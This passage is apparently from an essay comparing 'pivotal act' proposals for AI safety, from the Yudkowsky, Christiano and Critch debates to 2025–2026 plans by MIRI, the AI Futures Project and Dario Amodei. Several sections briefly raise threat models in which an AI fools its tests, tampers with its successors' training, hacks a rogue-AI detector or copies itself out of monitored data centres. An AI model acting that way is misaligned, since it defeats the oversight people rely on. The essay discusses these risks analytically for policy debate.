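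Christiano also expects AIs to be useful for this work before they are catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. They could learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects alongside many humans. People could also check the AIs' proposals, because checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it.

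Christiano also objects that a company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could dictate a new world order, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks only extreme confidence about politics could justify preferring this route to ordinary policy work, especially since Yudkowsky expects that the AI involved would very likely destroy the world. Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so they are better evidence of where he and Yudkowsky differ than of who is right.

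In the comments under Raemon's post, one critic, who had called the boundary around pivotal acts artificial, also says that the idea encourages people to look for heroic deeds. Heroism can sometimes prevent a nuclear plant disaster, but most of a plant's safety comes from many layers of protection that keep failures from spreading. The critic suggests that AI could become safer in a similar way, partly because aligned systems may perform better and so give developers a commercial reason to work on alignment. There might never be a moment that anyone recognized as decisive. The critic also challenges readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

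The concept's main defender, evidently Rob Bensinger of MIRI, replies that AGI is new, so the lack of precedents tells us little. People cannot use a general rule about complex systems to determine whether they are facing an exception. He does not believe a smooth process will lead to a good future without major deliberate action, and he expects humanity to die unless it uses some new technology to stop AGI from spreading. Raemon, who takes a middle position, adds that many vague plans would not end the danger even if people carried them all out.

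Whether moderate changes add up depends largely on whether every developer adopts them. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky's leading developer and the five that catch up each have an independent 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of the six does so is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Halving the risk from every developer would raise this to 38%, a second halving to 63%, and a third to 80%. Three ordinary-looking advances would then have nearly the same effect as the card that changes the share of red aces from 10% to 90%. But if one developer adopted none of them and had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of avoiding one could not exceed 10%, however careful the other five became.

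Christiano's proposals differ in how well they deal with that developer. Alignment research helps only if the developer uses it. A convincing demonstration might lead a government to step in. Using up free energy needs no cooperation from the developer, because it leaves any hostile AI with fewer resources to seize. In his list, Yudkowsky dismisses the gentler measures in advance, with the example of releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate. He writes that this would be "cool" but would not stop the next developer. He is probably right about the Twitter plan, but it is much weaker than Christiano's proposals.

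### The argument after four years

In 2026 a LessWrong user reviewed *AGI Ruin* point by point to see how it had held up. The reviewer still agrees that a weak, safe system does not stop rivals, but thinks Yudkowsky was probably wrong that people cannot decide not to build AGI. Training the most advanced models has become far more expensive, and making and running them requires the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. The reviewer therefore thinks governments could hold back AI for more than two years if they were serious. Yudkowsky and Soares now call for governments to stop AI development. A commenter answers that the original point already allowed for delay, and that someone in a small country with enough chips would eventually build AGI anyway. The two sides mostly disagree about how long a treaty could last.

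The reviewer also thinks the phrase "pivotal act" makes people overestimate how powerful an AI must be before it can help. Pausing AI progress, or building an AI that can align its successor, takes different skills from burning every GPU. An AI may also be able to gain some of these skills without the others, since companies spend billions of dollars training models on particular tasks and the models improve fastest at those tasks. Some commenters dispute this. One argues that special training can push a model only slightly ahead in one field, and that large gains come from making models better at everything. The same commenter says models are still poor at conceptual research, which alignment needs most. Another agrees with the reviewer, having seen training in one skill improve others less than expected.

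The reviewer judges Christiano's predictions favorably. Much as he expected, companies train models on huge numbers of short tasks, and scientists make advances by working closely with those models. The reviewer concludes that more of the useful acts are safe than Yudkowsky thought, because people remain involved and the AI's work resembles its training. A commenter objects that these advances are fairly ordinary and do not show whether anyone could trust an AGI to design and carry out a pivotal act. Another warns that danger could appear suddenly even if ability grows smoothly. Several models in a row might seem harmless, and then a slightly more capable one might learn to fool its tests, tamper with its successors' training and escape.

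They also disagree about whether people could check an AI's work. The reviewer, writing around April, says that a person could understand almost everything current models do if the models explained it. A commenter replies that people might need months or years to understand a design for GPU-burning nanotechnology, and even then would struggle to be sure that it attacked only GPUs. Machine-checked proofs partly support both views, because a computer can confirm an argument too long for anyone to read, but only if people can state exactly what the argument has to show. Nobody has such a statement for a safe pivotal act.

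## Who carries out the plan: one actor or many

Yudkowsky's stand-in for a pivotal act has a single project burning every GPU in the world. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks AGI developers should not be planning anything of the kind. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, attacked an argument he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
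2. If the first group to build safe AGI allows other projects to keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts that AGI is dangerous and that rivals left running would eventually cause a disaster. He would only change "the group allows" to "the world allows", and he objects that a developer does not have to stop its rivals alone. Well before AGI, a company will probably develop abilities that surprise people, and it can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

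He does not rule out force. He thinks humanity should have devices that can destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has leaked onto the internet. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build them.

Much of Critch's case concerns what happens before anyone acts. A company planning to shut down its rivals would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would distrust it, and as the staff grew and changed, its own members would start to distrust each other. Rivals would hear of the plan from departing employees, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and respond by racing harder and taking more risks. If the company obtained a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use it before anyone could intervene. Critch gives no example of an organization that went this way, so these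 are predictions. They still matter to whether a plan is safer than alignment, because preparing for a pivotal act could do harm even if nobody carried it out.

A commenter replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour pivotal acts picture a world like the present one, where they worry about extinction and most organizations do not. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations is no help if they cannot persuade the United Nations to care. On this view, they are more pessimistic than Critch about what evidence can achieve, but they have not made a logical error. That seems right, and it means the dispute is about what governments will do. Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Unlimited ability of either kind would remove the need for the other, but any realistic strategy needs some of both, and a shortage of one increases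 the need for the other.

### The AI immune system

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described what he wanted instead. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak and safe AI could prevent every other AGI, but concludes that if it is so dangerous to get the whole change from a single actor, people should try to get it from many. In his example, an "AI immune system", the internet becomes far more secure, and a network of devices stands ready to emit electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that disable electronics) at any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part.

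Critch asks readers to assume that the immune system would be enough, because his subject is how it comes about. He thinks a process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier, since nobody alarms others by preparing to transform the world alone. He does not predict that humanity will succeed.

Yudkowsky asked in reply how secure "way more secure" was, who would run the world dictatorship that operated the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague".

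The discussion underneath supports Yudkowsky. One participant, who knows computer security well, pointed out that engineers can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack, using fixed code, redundant hardware and very few inputs. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI would need many inputs and constant updates, so a clever AI could probably hack it. The first participant then suspected that a pulse emitter would amount to a missile with a small explosion, and asked what would happen if a system in the United States decided that a rogue AI was running in China. Even if many actors build such a network, someone still has to decide when it fires. Yudkowsky is right that Critch's example leaves out this frightening part. His objection shows that a fair comparison needs a more detailed proposal, not that every pivotal process must be as frightening as a pivotal act.

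### Abuse by the people in charge

Even if the technology works, the people who control it may misuse it. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* warns that an AGI's directors could give in to temptation and declare themselves God-Emperors, for example. Overseers face the same temptation and may be even less trustworthy, so oversight is not an easy remedy. The article suggests requiring both the programmers and the overseers to agree before a Task AGI carries out a task. Each group's agreement must also be necessary in practice. If the overseers could rebuild the technology in a month so that it obeyed only them, the programmers' veto would delay them by only about a month.

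Distributing power among many actors therefore helps only if none of them can quickly stop needing the others. Three plans from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to examine on this point and on three simpler questions: whether the plan binds rival developers, what remains in place if it succeeds, and how the danger finally ends.

### An international halt

MIRI's technical governance team wants governments to stop the race. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations used, measured in FLOP. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither. The upper limit is strict,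 since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a leading AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The coalition would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it unavoidable, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs a hundred times the legal limit today would fit under it in a little over four years. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers.

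Scher and colleagues' plan would restrict rival developers more tightly than either of the other plans would. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese deal without global enforcement would gain a couple of years. They therefore want to pressure countries that stay out, starting with export controls and sanctions and escalating, if necessary, to other ways of disrupting a project. They at least state openly the coercion that Yudkowsky accused Critch of leaving vague.

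If the agreement succeeded, today's AI and specialized systems such as self-driving cars would stay in use, and the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a country could abandon the agreement and build superintelligence before others could react, which is Arbital's problem of the one-month veto. They considered scrapping the chips, which might make this take a decade or more, but chose to keep them to allow safe uses and make the agreement more politically appealing.

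Supporters of a rival plan complain that this one has no way to end its restrictions. Scher and colleagues do suggest conditions for lifting them, including an alignment field with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. Defenders add that the governing body could approve new development whenever someone made a credible case that it was safe. They also say that MIRI has always wanted superintelligence eventually, preferably after enhanced humans have worked on alignment.

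So the plan has an exit, but reaching it would be difficult. Scher and colleagues consider it an irresponsible gamble to rely on AIs to do the alignment research, and their limits on training would keep researchers from studying more capable models. People would have to make most of the progress themselves, which may take decades. If the agreement held, it would stop careless developers, which is a very large change. Whether it would also open a clear path to a good future depends on whether governments would keep it up for that long and whether people could solve alignment without much more powerful AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist today, and propose to start with smaller steps such as transparency measures.

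### A slowdown until 2040

The rival plan is "Plan A," from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The same team wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that ended in disaster. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, summarizes the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

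The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. All of these go into data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit. Each country regulates its own companies, and other countries join in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth. The team assumes each side will cheat as much as it can, but calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

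Unlike MIRI's agreement, Plan A lets AI keep improving, up to a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside sealed data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them. The network connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs control over things like nuclear weapons, while elected and other human leaders keep making ordinary policy. Superintelligence comes after that. Plan A thus explains how the danger ends, and if it succeeds, it leaves behind both aligned AI and a tested way of restraining governments that might misuse that AI.

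The plan depends on the deal lasting. Alexander gives the risk of collapse as the main reason not to go more slowly, citing the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted only a few years. If, for illustration, such a deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57% chance of surviving the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 and a 21% chance of surviving 30 years. This favours Plan A over a halt of several decades, though a 43% chance of collapse by 2040 is still high.

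A collapse of the deal could also be worse than never having made it, because both countries would restart the race with far more chips. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, says that under the plan each side could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres, or each could build them where its rival can destroy them without starting a world war. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal broke down, both would lose roughly what they had gained since signing it. This is a better answer to Arbital's warning than inspection alone, provided that a government about to cheat could not protect its data centres first.

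Research is a harder problem. Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods and hidden biases. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong fears that somebody will publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make watching giant data centres largely useless. The commenter would punish researchers for sharing such ideas. Others point out in reply that Plan A does include serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy is also dangerous, because if only the American and Chinese governments had the algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing.

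According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Together these figures imply only a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. The low figure comes mostly from doubt that anyone will try the plan, so it counts heavily against Plan A as a prediction but much less as a recommendation. Of the three plans, it has the clearest path to a good outcome, but that path depends on a forecast that expert-level AIs, which may not be trustworthy themselves, can solve alignment within about a decade. If they cannot, the pause can continue indefinitely, and Plan A then faces the same question as MIRI's agreement about whether it can last.

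### Rules for the leading developers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general power to pace development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Under the general power, Amodei would rather block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching safeguards than cap the computing power spent on research. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) describes the combined effect as close to a licence to train.

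Such a law would bind every frontier developer in the country, including careless ones. A dangerous training run would also need approval from both the company and its government, which is roughly Arbital's rule. But an American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei supports both cooperation with China on safety and export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

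Critics doubt that the wait would achieve much. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports it as a first step but, as Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimated delays are:

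| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | 2 weeks | 2 months* | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months* | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

\* For a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The agreement between the estimates is weak evidence, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. The estimates also leave out the power to block a model altogether, which could cause a much longer delay if an agency used it. Still, in September Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two", and the proposed wait alone would gain far less.

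Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competition and investors. That pressure is a good argument for a law. Häggström thinks slowing down is not enough. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he raises the reduced speed from 50 to 85 and insists that the driver has to stop the car.

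If the law worked, the same companies would keep building ever more powerful AI under closer supervision, and the danger would have no definite end. Amodei expects good choices to make the risks "very small", and promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. As Mowshowitz complains, Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The law would be better than no law, and it is probably the easiest of the three plans to enact. But it offers a clear way out of the danger only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, or if the time gained leads to a deal with China.

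### What exactly is the difficulty?

All three plans need rivals to cooperate, which many people consider nearly impossible. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questions this in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). She observes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei all call AI a huge and imminent risk while they race to build it, and asks whether a pause would really fail if the four of them decided on one together. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them was a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. They would need China's leader to agree, but Grace asks whether he refuses to talk to them or wants nothing that they have. Her essay consists mostly of such questions, which are fair because anyone who calls coordination impossible should be able to name the obstacle.

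By December there were some answers. One is that Amodei considers a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely. Another is disagreement about enforcement. On the day Amodei published his proposal, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes. But as Parekh points out, Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run, while the OpenAI essay mentions no role for government.

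Getting China to agree is a further obstacle. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. This makes it hard to persuade China to accept Amodei's combination of cooperation and export controls. Plan A's enforced tie should appeal more to China, which is behind, but it would require American leaders to give up their lead.

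These obstacles are serious, but they consist of what particular people want and will accept, and Critch argued that evidence could change that. This change has begun. The heads of the AI companies have signed a White House accord on superintelligence, independent evaluators have started work inside Anthropic, and the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. None of this yet forces a careless developer to stop. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of Congress in January and may pass a bill, but the president, who has dismissed calls for regulation, would still have to sign it.
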